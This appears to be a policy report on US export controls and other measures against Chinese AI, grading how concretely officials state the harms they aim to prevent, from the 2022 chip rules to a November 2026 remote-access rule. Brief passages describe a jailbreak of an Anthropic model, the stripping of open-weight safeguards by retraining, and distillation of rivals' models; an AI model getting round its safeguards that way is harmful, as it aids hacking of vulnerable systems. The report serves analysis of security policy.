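# China as an AI adversary: which harms US policy is meant to prevent, and how clearly they are stated

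## The policies at issue and the questions a complete threat model answers

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the technology behind artificial intelligence (AI). The restrictions began with specialised chips and the machines that make them. They now cover rented computing power too, and the US government has begun removing Chinese AI models from its own offices. Biden and Trump administration officials have defended these measures on national security grounds, citing dangers that include military use, hacking, theft of American technology, surveillance, economic dependence and a Chinese lead in AI itself. Critics reply that officials often name these dangers without explaining how they would come about, and that the measures go further than the stated reasons justify.

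One of the newest measures is a rule on remote access, which came into force on 19 November 2026. Remote access means renting the use of chips over a network without possessing them. For example, a company in Shanghai that may not import the best American processors can rent them in a data centre in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule. BIS is the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, which forbid sending listed goods, software or services to certain countries or users without a licence. An exporter now needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or whose ultimate parent is based there. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues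 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a design from 2022. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion.

Without the rule, Chinese companies would presumably rent more American chips. BIS gives roughly that reason in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI), saying that the rule keeps companies from using third countries to get around existing restrictions. Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, goes further and describes the aim as limiting China's ability to train its best models on American chips. Suppose a Chinese company does train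 an excellent model in Malaysia. The Chinese army might use it to plan an invasion, hackers might use it to break into a power company, or a business might use it to answer customer emails at a tenth of the price an American firm charges. The case for the rule, and what the rule should cover, depends on which of these uses is the concern. A rule meant to prevent army planning software would not need to cover a shopping site that rents chips to recommend shoes, while a rule meant to keep China from leading in AI generally would need to cover almost any large rental.

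### Compute, weights and distillation

The Malaysian data centre rents out compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. To train a model, a developer feeds it enormous quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs improve. For frontier models, the most capable of the day, this takes many thousands of chips working together. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, uses a little more compute for every answer. A shortage of compute for training delays the arrival of a better model, while a shortage for inference limits how many copies can work at once. The limit on copies may matter more for something like mass surveillance, which involves doing an ordinary task a billion times.

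US policy has shifted from restricting chips for training AI models towards restricting chips for running them. In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, a critical history of the controls, Triolo recounts that officials targeted training chips in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later, after Nvidia had redesigned its products to stay within them. Officials then found that the next redesign, the H20, was very good at running models. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20 too.

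A trained model's internal numbers are called its weights. Some developers keep them secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish them, and the result is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. Publishing the weights alone does not make a model open source. Kevin Xu, an investor who writes about Chinese technology, points out in *Kevin Xu on the State of the AI Arms Race* (Frazier, Xu and Patja, 2024) that most developers of "open" models release the weights but withhold the training data and code. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, which matters for policy in two ways. First, an American firm can run a Chinese model on its own machines without sending its data to China. Second, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of how to govern open-weight models, stresses that nobody can recall a released model and that users can remove its built-in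 safeguards by further training.

Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. The copier sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This requires one or more accounts, sometimes thousands, but no access to the stronger model's weights. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

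Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of making civilian technology and firms serve the armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). American arguments rely heavily on it to connect commercial AI companies to weapons. Triolo calls the policy vague and diffuse and says that every country's military draws on civilian technology. Even if Triolo is wrong, the policy's existence does not show that a particular company works for the PLA.

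### The measures that need a justification

Seven kinds of measure are in force, under discussion or recently withdrawn.

- Chip controls. In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it widened the requirement in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It then relaxed part of it: with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), some chips moved from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.
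- Controls on chipmaking equipment. These date from the same month in 2022 and aim to stop China from producing equivalent chips itself. BIS extended them in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, and a new control on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, came in the same round.
- Limits on remote access. Besides the rule of November 2026, BIS has told exporters, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the licence requirement for chips follows a company's Chinese headquarters, wherever in the world the purchasing subsidiary is located.
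- The Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Triolo counts more than a thousand Chinese firms added since 2022. In July 2026 Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought it all but certain that more technology companies would follow, in order to protect American investment in frontier models.
- Action against distillation. This is mostly still a plan. By mid-October the government had listed no Chinese model developer over distillation, as Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports, and the main defences were technical ones that American developers had built themselves. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, urged the government to impose costs on those who extract capabilities illicitly.
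- Restrictions on Chinese models at home. The Department of Homeland Security has ordered federal civilian agencies to remove the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and to buy no more of them. The order also covers third-party products built on DeepSeek's, but exempts national security systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). For private companies the administration is considering a duty to disclose their use of Chinese models, a plan described in AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).
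- Controls on exporting American models. In January 2025 BIS created a licence requirement for the weights of certain advanced closed models, in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The next administration declined to enforce it and formally repealed it in November 2026. Meanwhile, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality and switched the models off for everyone, as Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

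These measures act on different things. A chip control may keep a Chinese laboratory short of compute, but it does nothing about a model whose weights have already been widely downloaded. Removing DeepSeek from a federal office protects that office's data but does not weaken the PLA. So a general statement that Chinese AI is dangerous, even if true, cannot justify all seven measures.

### Seven questions

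Before security engineers buy a defence, they write a threat model, a structured account of how someone could attack a system and what would stop them. Adam Shostack, who worked on the method at Microsoft, reduces it to four questions: what are we building, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do it well? For an engineer protecting a hospital's patient records, knowing that hackers are dangerous isn't enough to choose a defence. She writes down who might want the records, such as a ransomware gang or a nosy employee, how each would get in, and what the hospital and its patients would lose. Then she can match defences to attacks. Encrypting the laptops protects the records from a thief who steals one from a car, but not from an employee who has a password.

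Applied to national policy, a threat model is an account of who could do what harm to whom, by what steps, and how a given measure would stop it. This account can be broken down into seven questions. The good answers below all come from one invented case, in which a PLA unit plans to black out American ports. They illustrate the level of detail needed and are not factual findings.

| Question | A good answer | A poor answer |
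|---|---|---|
| 1. Who acts, and why? | A PLA hacking unit that wants to delay American ships during a crisis over Taiwan | "China"; "our adversaries" |
| 2. With what AI capability? | A model that finds unknown flaws in power-grid software without expert help | "Advanced AI" |
| 3. By what steps? | The unit obtains the model, finds a flaw, enters the grid operators' networks, waits, and cuts the power on the chosen day | "AI will strengthen China's military" |
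| 4. Whom does it harm, and how badly? | Two million people lose power for a week; ships sail ten days late | "National security" |
| 5. By when? | Within two years, at the rate at which test scores on this task are rising | "In the coming era" |
| 6. On what evidence? | Earlier break-ins by the same unit; published tests of comparable models | "Experts warn" |
| 7. What difference does the policy make? | It delays the unit by eighteen months, and the operators need twelve to repair their software | "It will slow China down" |

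If one of the good answers is wrong, someone who knows the facts can show it. For example, if the operators need three years, the delay is too short, and the policy needs to be supplemented or replaced. "It will slow China down" is hard to disprove because almost any outcome is compatible with it.

The fourth question calls for a final harm, meaning something bad in itself, such as a blackout or a lost war. Much of the talk about AI and China concerns intermediate steps. A smuggled chip, for example, does harm only through what somebody later does with it, and several things may have to happen first: the buyer trains a model, the model turns out to be good enough, the PLA adopts it, and the adoption changes the course of a battle. If each of those four events had an even chance of following from the one before, the smuggled chip would lead to the changed battle about one time in sixteen.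 There can still be good reasons to act early in the chain. Compute feeds nearly every use of AI, so one control at that point might reduce several final harms together, and chips are easier to monitor than intentions. But anyone who argues this way should list the harms, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the control reduces them.

The first two questions separate intent from capability. In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer proposed that a state perceives a threat roughly as the product of another state's estimated capability and its estimated intent, so if either is zero, it perceives no threat. British nuclear missiles could destroy American cities, but Americans don't worry about them because they see no intent to attack. Military planners often prefer to look at capability alone because a government can change its mind in a week, whereas an arsenal takes years to build.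 This shortcut works better for missiles than for AI. Missiles have few peaceful uses, while a model that writes good computer code might serve a bank, a games studio or a hacking unit. Proof that China has such a model is therefore weak evidence of which harm to expect, and analysts also need evidence about intent, such as doctrine, purchases and past conduct.

The seventh question is the one that the remote-access rule raised at the start, and it has a simple arithmetical form. Write *p₀* for the probability of the harm without the policy, *p₁* for its probability with the policy, and *H* for the size of the harm. The policy's expected benefit is then

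(*p₀* − *p₁*) × *H*,

and the policy is worth having if this exceeds what it costs. Suppose a blackout would do $50 billion of damage, and a rule lowers its probability from 4% to 3%. The rule is worth $500 million. If the hackers could get an equally good model elsewhere, the probability stays at 4% and the rule is worth nothing, however terrible the blackout. The difference can even be negative. Triolo believes that the chip controls have sped up the growth of China's own chip industry, and if that is right, some of the dangers may be larger with the controls than without them. Nobody has precise values for these probabilities where AI is concerned. The formula is useful anyway, because it shows that describing a horrifying *H* leaves most of the work undone.

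### The centrifuge and the race

It is fair to ask for this much detail because some security policies already supply it. For example, the dozens of governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group require licences to export parts for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The policy is meant to prevent shipments like one bound for Libya in October 2003, when American and European authorities diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to an Italian port and found thousands of centrifuge parts on board.

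All seven questions can be answered for Libya, most of them with a name or a number. The actor was Muammar Gaddafi's government, which wanted a nuclear weapon and had ordered the equipment from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The capability was industrial-scale enrichment. Libya would have linked thousands of centrifuges together, fed uranium gas through them until it reached weapons grade, turned the product into metal and built a bomb, for which Khan's network had also supplied drawings. A single bomb can kill tens of thousands of people in a city, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount at which a bomb can no longer be ruled out. The date was some years off, since inspectors later found only small test assemblies. The evidence included informants inside the network and then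 the cargo itself. The policy made a difference because Libya couldn't manufacture the precision parts and couldn't produce bomb fuel without them.

The licensing rules still failed to stop the parts, because a factory in Malaysia had made them and Malaysia was outside the suppliers' group. It took spies and a diverted ship to stop them. A detailed threat model can also be wrong. In 2002 the US government maintained that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges. That claim was also about a named programme and a particular product, but it was wrong. American investigators concluded after the invasion that the tubes were for rockets. Specialists at the US Department of Energy had doubted the claim beforehand, and they could do so because it was specific enough for them to compare the tubes' dimensions with those of a centrifuge.

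The sentence "China must not win the AI race" names a country but no person or body within it, and no motive, capability, victim, date, evidence or particular policy. It also gives no steps leading to harm, because winning and what the winner would do next are left undefined. People who want to ban sales of Nvidia's chips to China have appealed to the race, and so have people who want to allow them, on the theory that Chinese developers will then keep depending on American products. Official statements often use such language. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), welcomed the remote-access rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). A press statement is a poor place for detailed analysis, and the missing parts can be filled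 in. Some people mean that the first country to build vastly superior AI could overpower all the others. That claim includes steps and is specific enough to be right or wrong, which the bare sentence is not.

Public accounts of a threat can fall anywhere between the centrifuge and race examples, so this report sorts threats into three grades. A threat is *specified* if its public account answers all seven questions concretely enough for an outsider to check the answers. It is *partly specified* if the account names a final harm and traces steps that lead to it, but leaves at least one of the other questions open or answers it only in general terms. It is *asserted* if the account names no final harm or gives no steps that lead to one.

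A grade measures how well the case for a policy is stated, not how great the danger is. The threat from the Iraqi tubes was specified, but the tubes were harmless. A threat that is only asserted may still be real, and the people asserting it may know more than they can publish. The House Homeland Security Committee's report on Chinese models, for example, has a classified annex. A citizen or legislator without a clearance can grade only what is published, and has to decide separately how far to trust the people who have read the rest.

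## What official documents say the harm is

An American export rule begins with a preamble, where the agency explains its reasons, followed by the binding text, which sets out what companies may not ship without a licence. Statements of harm are nearly always in the preamble, often in a single sentence, and the binding text would have the same effect without them.

A rule's statement of purpose can show what harm it is meant to prevent. For example, the preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's remote-access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states that large amounts of computing power can be used to train and run advanced models, that such models would be "capable of supporting" military and intelligence work, and that this work "could threaten U.S. national security". The harm is therefore a threat to national security, three steps removed from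 the rented chips. Each step is described only as a possibility ("can", "capable of", "could"), which is honest but leaves unclear whether the harm would occur one time in five or one time in fifty thousand.

"National security" is also a broad category of harm. Drafters use the phrase in every export rule because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports on grounds of national security and foreign policy. Congress declared in the same act that national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science, technology and manufacturing. The phrase can therefore cover both a Chinese warhead and a Chinese company that overtakes an American one. To tell which is meant, a reader needs the examples that follow the phrase, if there are any. Exemptions also help because they show what the drafters considered harmless.

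### From two generations ahead to the largest possible lead

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and that American forces could lose their technical advantage in that time unless they adopted AI faster. They also said adversaries might use AI against Americans by tailoring propaganda to individuals, searching harvested personal data for people to manipulate, speeding up cyberattacks, and engineering pathogens.

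The commissioners' target for chips was for the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in the most advanced microelectronics. A generation is one step in shrinking transistors and takes manufacturers roughly two or three years. An engineer who knew what Chinese factories were producing in volume could tell whether the United States was meeting the target. But the commissioners took the number from long-standing American practice and did not derive it from any of the harms on their list. A two-generation lead might be ample for keeping a radar ahead of its rivals but useless against a propaganda campaign that runs on old chips.

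Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, dropped the target on 16 September 2022 in a speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to carry on the commission's work. Sullivan said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" because advanced logic and memory chips were foundational to so much else.

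Once a country reaches the goal of a two-generation lead, anyone who wants tighter controls needs another argument. The goal of the largest possible lead has no such endpoint, because any chip China can still buy makes the gap smaller than it could be. So there is always a case for one more restriction, and an official who wants to stop adding them has to explain why.

An open-ended aim of keeping a wide lead gives some protection against uses of AI that nobody has thought of yet. ChatGPT appeared ten weeks after the speech, and a list of dangerous AI applications drawn up that September would soon have looked dated. But the same argument would justify withholding almost anything useful, including gas turbines, and it offers no way to decide how much lost trade an extra year of lead is worth. Sullivan was more concrete about Russia, saying that export controls imposed after the invasion of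 Ukraine could over time degrade an adversary's capabilities on the battlefield. That claim specifies who is harmed and how the controls would reduce the harm, and an analyst can test it by counting missiles.

### Warheads, jamming and facial recognition

BIS issued its first big chip rule three weeks later, on 7 October 2022, and its officials explained their reasons in much more detail than Sullivan had. They wrote that China could use advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons of mass destruction, make military decisions faster and more accurately, and commit human rights abuses. The military applications they listed included logistics, electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming, and they listed facial recognition as an application for human rights abuses.

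This partly answers the seven questions. The rule named actors: it tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including national supercomputing centres, a defence university and companies that make face-recognition software. It also gave steps: a chip goes into a supercomputer, which then simulates a weapon or trains a model. On the military side, BIS did not say what a Chinese headquarters would do with the time saved by faster planning software, or how much time it would save.

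In 2022, the human rights threat was stated more completely than the threat from faster military decisions, which lacked a final harm. Chips power cameras, cameras help authorities detain people, and abusing people is bad in itself. This report therefore grades the threat of abuses as partly specified.

BIS defined the machines far more exactly than the harm. The rule defined a supercomputer as one that performs 100 quadrillion calculations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. Exporters need numbers like these to know whether they are breaking the law. The rule gives no number for the harm, perhaps partly because exporters can fill in a licence application without one.

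Officials soon shortened the explanation. When the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced its wider rule of October 2023, it said the first rule was meant to restrict exports "that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance efforts". The phrase "military modernization" replaced the earlier references to warheads, jamming and logistics.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes US actions since 2018 as serving two purposes: sustaining the US lead in advanced chips and related AI, and slowing China's development of competitive capabilities, including in defence and intelligence. A policy can serve the first purpose without serving the second. If an American company sells China a chip one generation behind the best, the United States keeps its lead, but the Chinese military may still get what it needs for a targeting system. Officials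 concerned with the lead could approve a sale that officials concerned with the targeting system would have to reject.

### Malicious actors everywhere, then a race

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a move from controls on China and a few other countries to a system that also governed where buyers could install chips and how they had to secure them. The party considered a threat changed too. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI away from "malicious actors", a group that includes terrorists and criminals as well as states.

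The White House fact sheet that accompanied the rule listed the development of weapons of mass destruction, powerful offensive cyber operations, and human rights abuses such as mass surveillance. In 2022 the concern about weapons had largely been that government laboratories would run simulations on supercomputers. By 2025 officials also feared that a capable model might let people without expert training build such weapons. To address this, the rule covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, on the theory that this much computation produces dangerous abilities.

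Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo gave a simpler reason at the launch, saying that the United States led the world in AI development and chip design and that it was critical to keep it that way (Fortune, 2025). The rule included a rough measure of this lead, as it would have required the largest American cloud companies to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

When it declined to enforce the rule in May 2025, the Trump administration complained that the rule would stifle American innovation and insult friendly countries by putting them in a second tier. Officials objected to these side effects, but did not say that the harms the rule was meant to prevent were unlikely, or that they had found a less damaging way to prevent them.

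Two months later the administration published its own strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan begins with a race for global dominance, and predicts that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It argues that advanced computing power enables "novel military capabilities", so denying it to adversaries is a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security, but it does not say which capabilities. Its proposals are more concrete, and include location checks built into chips and tighter controls on the components of chipmaking machines. The plan makes a thinner public case for denying China chips than the 2022 preamble did, and only asserts the threat.

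The plan is more careful elsewhere. It calls for the government to test Chinese models for backdoors (hidden ways in for an attacker) that could matter if a power company or a hospital relied on the software, and to check how closely the models' answers follow the CCP's positions. Here the plan identifies a possible victim and a mechanism, and it treats the danger as something to investigate.

### One directive and three reasons

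The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was very good at finding flaws in software, so Anthropic had given it only to selected organisations, which were supposed to use it to repair their own systems. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards against hacking. Alvin Wang Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser, two critics of the controls, note in passing in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that the United States had never before applied export controls to a model rather than to chips. The 2025 control on model weights had never been put into practice.

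Three explanations came out over the next few days. Anthropic gave the first that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that the letter contained no details of the security concern, but that Anthropic understood the problem to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Officials had described the technique only verbally. It essentially involved asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and Anthropic said it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, confirmed the next day that a jailbreak was behind the order, but he thought it serious and accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of refusing to fix it.

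The second explanation came from the news site Semafor. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported on 13 June that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The report relied on one anonymous source familiar with the matter, and Albergotti wrote that it was unclear which organisation was involved or how it had got in. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the White House had not brought up Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. The Washington Post then reported that officials had been alarmed to find that the recipients of Mythos included a South Korean telecommunications company that they believed had links to China. *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* identifies the company as SK Telecom,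 which told a Korean newspaper that the insider's remarks lacked verified facts.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter to Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the company's models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls his choice of legal basis odd. The regulation he relied on concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but the order also covered a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's office.

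All three could be true at once. A jailbreak is more alarming if hostile spies are already using the model. But each of them, taken alone, calls for a different response:

- If the danger was the jailbreak, the remedy was to repair the safeguard. Excluding foreigners would not have helped much, because an American criminal can type the same prompt.
- If a China-linked group had got into Mythos, Anthropic needed to know which customer's access to cut off. Fable's safeguards had little to do with it.
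- If the fear was future use by military intelligence, the company needed better checks on who its customers were, and time to build them. It got about ninety minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary.

Within a week, members of Congress asked for the missing factual basis for finding an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Lutnick had already withdrawn the order by then.

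The clearest short account of the danger came from two critics, Graylin and Rosenwasser, who argue that export controls are the wrong tool. They concede that a model as strong as Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems if its safeguards failed. That account includes a capability, a condition and a target, which is more than officials offered in public. The officials may have had good intelligence about a particular group that they did not want to reveal. If so, the jailbreak was a poor substitute, because Anthropic could examine it and say that it was minor.

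### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing time over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule closes most of that gap. Several provisions add to the licence requirement for data centres that supply "significant" computing power to Chinese companies.

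- The requirement also covers customers from Macau and from every country under an American arms embargo, of which there are more than twenty. Officials will decide case by case.
- Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several sites, because Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centres count as one. If a data centre takes on such a customer after its chips have arrived, it needs a licence then.
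- Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Chips bound for Malaysia and the four other countries with a diversion risk need a licence whoever the customer is. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.
- Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system.

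*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used its powers under the 2018 act to skip the usual public comment before the rule took effect. The rule is already in force, but companies and critics may comment on it until January 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release refers to technologies "exploited in ways that threaten U.S. national security" but gives no example. Most of the text is about stopping circumvention of existing controls. That is a good reason for the rule if those controls are justified, but the explanation of the harm then has to come from the 2022 and 2023 rules. The release also states, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so it is a little unclear who defined the threat.

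The preamble gives examples of activities that could threaten national security: more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, coordinated cyber-espionage, targeted cyber-disruption, "algorithmic theft" and "weaponized disinformation". The press release mentions none of these.

Most of the items are intermediate steps toward harm. An improved missile does harm only when someone fires it, and espionage does harm through what the spies do with what they learn. Cyber-disruption comes closest to a final harm, since a hospital without working computers is bad in itself. For that item, the preamble gives at least an outline of the steps, in which a company rents chips and trains a model, and someone uses the model in an attack, so the threat is partly specified, though barely. Algorithmic theft is harder to follow. Rented chips in Malaysia don't obviously help anyone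 steal an algorithm, although a Chinese developer could use them to train a copy on an American model's answers, which may be what the drafters meant.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because these "do not pose the same national security threat". So the drafters were not trying to deny Chinese companies computing power in general. An online shop in Hangzhou, for example, may rent as many chips as it likes to recommend products. But the exemption is hard to reconcile with the fear of disinformation, given that Congress passed a law in 2024 to force the sale of TikTok partly because its recommender might promote Chinese propaganda. The two are consistent only if the drafters were worried about models that write propaganda and not about the systems that spread it.

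A larger change is in the legal test. In May 2025 BIS had warned exporters that they might need a licence if they knew that a data centre's customer would train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Exporters therefore had to consider the harm itself. Under the new rule they consider where the customer's parent company has its headquarters and how many chips the customer will use. This is much easier to enforce, because a company's plans are easier to conceal than the location of its headquarters. It also means that a Chinese developer of translation software needs the same licence as a weapons laboratory, and only the preamble explains why.

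Readers have filled in the details of that explanation differently. Johnson links the rule to growing concern about hacking and bioweapon design. Morrison Foerster places it in a longer effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use for frontier models, "for military and civilian purposes", as part of an economic and military struggle. If Chinese business software flourished, the rule could still succeed on Johnson's reading, but the law firm's reading would count that as at least a partial failure.

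### What became clearer and what became vaguer

Between 2021 and 2026, officials became more precise about what they control. They replaced the target of two chip generations with performance scores, then a count of training operations, and then a limit on rented computing power. They also described AI's role more clearly, as drafters in 2026 distinguished training a model from running one.

The measure of success has become less specific. Nobody has replaced the commission's two generations with another figure for how far behind China should be, and an official could not tell from "as large of a lead as possible" or "dominance" when to stop. The actor of concern has also changed more than once, from China and 28 named organisations to malicious actors anywhere, and then to every company headquartered in particular countries. Human rights abuses were prominent in 2022 and still present in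 January 2025, but they are missing from the examples in the 2026 preamble. Those examples are introduced with "e.g.", so the omission proves little about what the drafters believe, but someone who supports the controls because of surveillance can no longer cite that list.

| Document | Harm named | Steps given | Evidence cited | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission report, March 2021 | Loss of military advantage; propaganda, cyberattacks, pathogens | Several, in outline | China's published plans to lead in AI | Two chip generations ahead |
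| Sullivan's speech, September 2022 | Loss of the lead in foundational technology | Chips underlie other technologies | None for the new aim | "As large of a lead as possible" |
| BIS chip rule, October 2022 | Weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions, human rights abuses | From chip to supercomputer to weapon, plan or camera | Organisations already on the Entity List | None |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations, mass surveillance | Malicious actors obtain chips or model weights | Expected abilities of models above a training threshold | Half of the largest American cloud companies' AI computing power stays at home |
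| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | "Novel military capabilities"; losing the race | None for chips; backdoors for Chinese models | None for chips; orders tests of Chinese models | "Dominance" |
| Directive to Anthropic, June 2026 | Use by foreign military intelligence | None in public beyond a jailbreak | A verbal account of the jailbreak | None |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Weapons, espionage, cyber-disruption, theft, disinformation | From rented chips to a model to its use | A finding that chips are likelier to be diverted through five countries | To "undermine" access; no figure in the summary |

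## Military use by the People's Liberation Army

An official who warns that AI will strengthen China's armed forces may be referring to any of four uses: finding targets, advising commanders, running swarms of drones or designing weapons. These uses need different kinds of AI. A large language model that summarises intelligence reports may need a server with eight powerful BIS-restricted chips, whereas the software that lets a drone recognise a tank has to run on a chip the drone can carry. A chip control could therefore hamper the language model without affecting the drone.

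### Intelligentization

Chinese military writers describe the modernisation of their forces in three stages. Mechanization brought engines and armour, informatization brought networks and data, and "intelligentization" adds AI. The Chinese government said in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was approaching. The PLA now pursues the second and third stages together, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The PLA wants to gather vast amounts of data and use AI to decide faster and strike more precisely.

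PLA strategists hope to win by paralysing an enemy's system of sensors, networks, headquarters and weapons with strikes on a few critical points. They call this doctrine "system destruction warfare", and they want AI to help find those points. Near Taiwan, one such point might be a radar aircraft that a dozen American ships depend on for warning. Most American accounts of the danger are less specific about what the PLA would attack.

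Chinese officers disagree about how far AI will change war. In January 2025 *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, published an essay by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University. Hu was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They wrote that many people expect today's models only to improve existing weapons, but argued that AI as intelligent as a human would be far more disruptive. They also doubted that humans could control it, and thought that inexperience would lead each side to overestimate the other. Some senior PLA thinkers evidently take human-level AI seriously, but an essay is weak evidence that the PLA has a programme to build it.

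### What the PLA has tried to buy

Better evidence comes from tenders, the notices in which PLA units invite companies to bid for work. Probasco and colleagues used keywords and a language model to pick out more than 9,000 AI-related tenders from 2023 and 2024. The model also translated the tenders, and the researchers read a large subset themselves. They concentrated on command, communications, intelligence and targeting, and mostly left out robots and chips.

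They found the PLA experimenting in every domain from the seabed to orbit, but found no tenders for major weapons. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests the tenders were for prototypes. They did not count the tenders by purpose because many were too vague to classify. They do not cite individual tenders because the documents are sensitive, and the documents have since disappeared from the internet, so outsiders largely have to trust the researchers' reading.

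A companion study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), examined 2,857 notices of contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. According to Army Recognition, a defence news site, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract, and 764 contracts went to "nontraditional vendors", companies from outside the old defence industry. These awards are better evidence of military-civil fusion than the policy's own documents, because they show the PLA choosing civilian suppliers. The PLA was already doing so by 2021, when a CSET study identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the PLA, most of them private technology companies founded after 2010.

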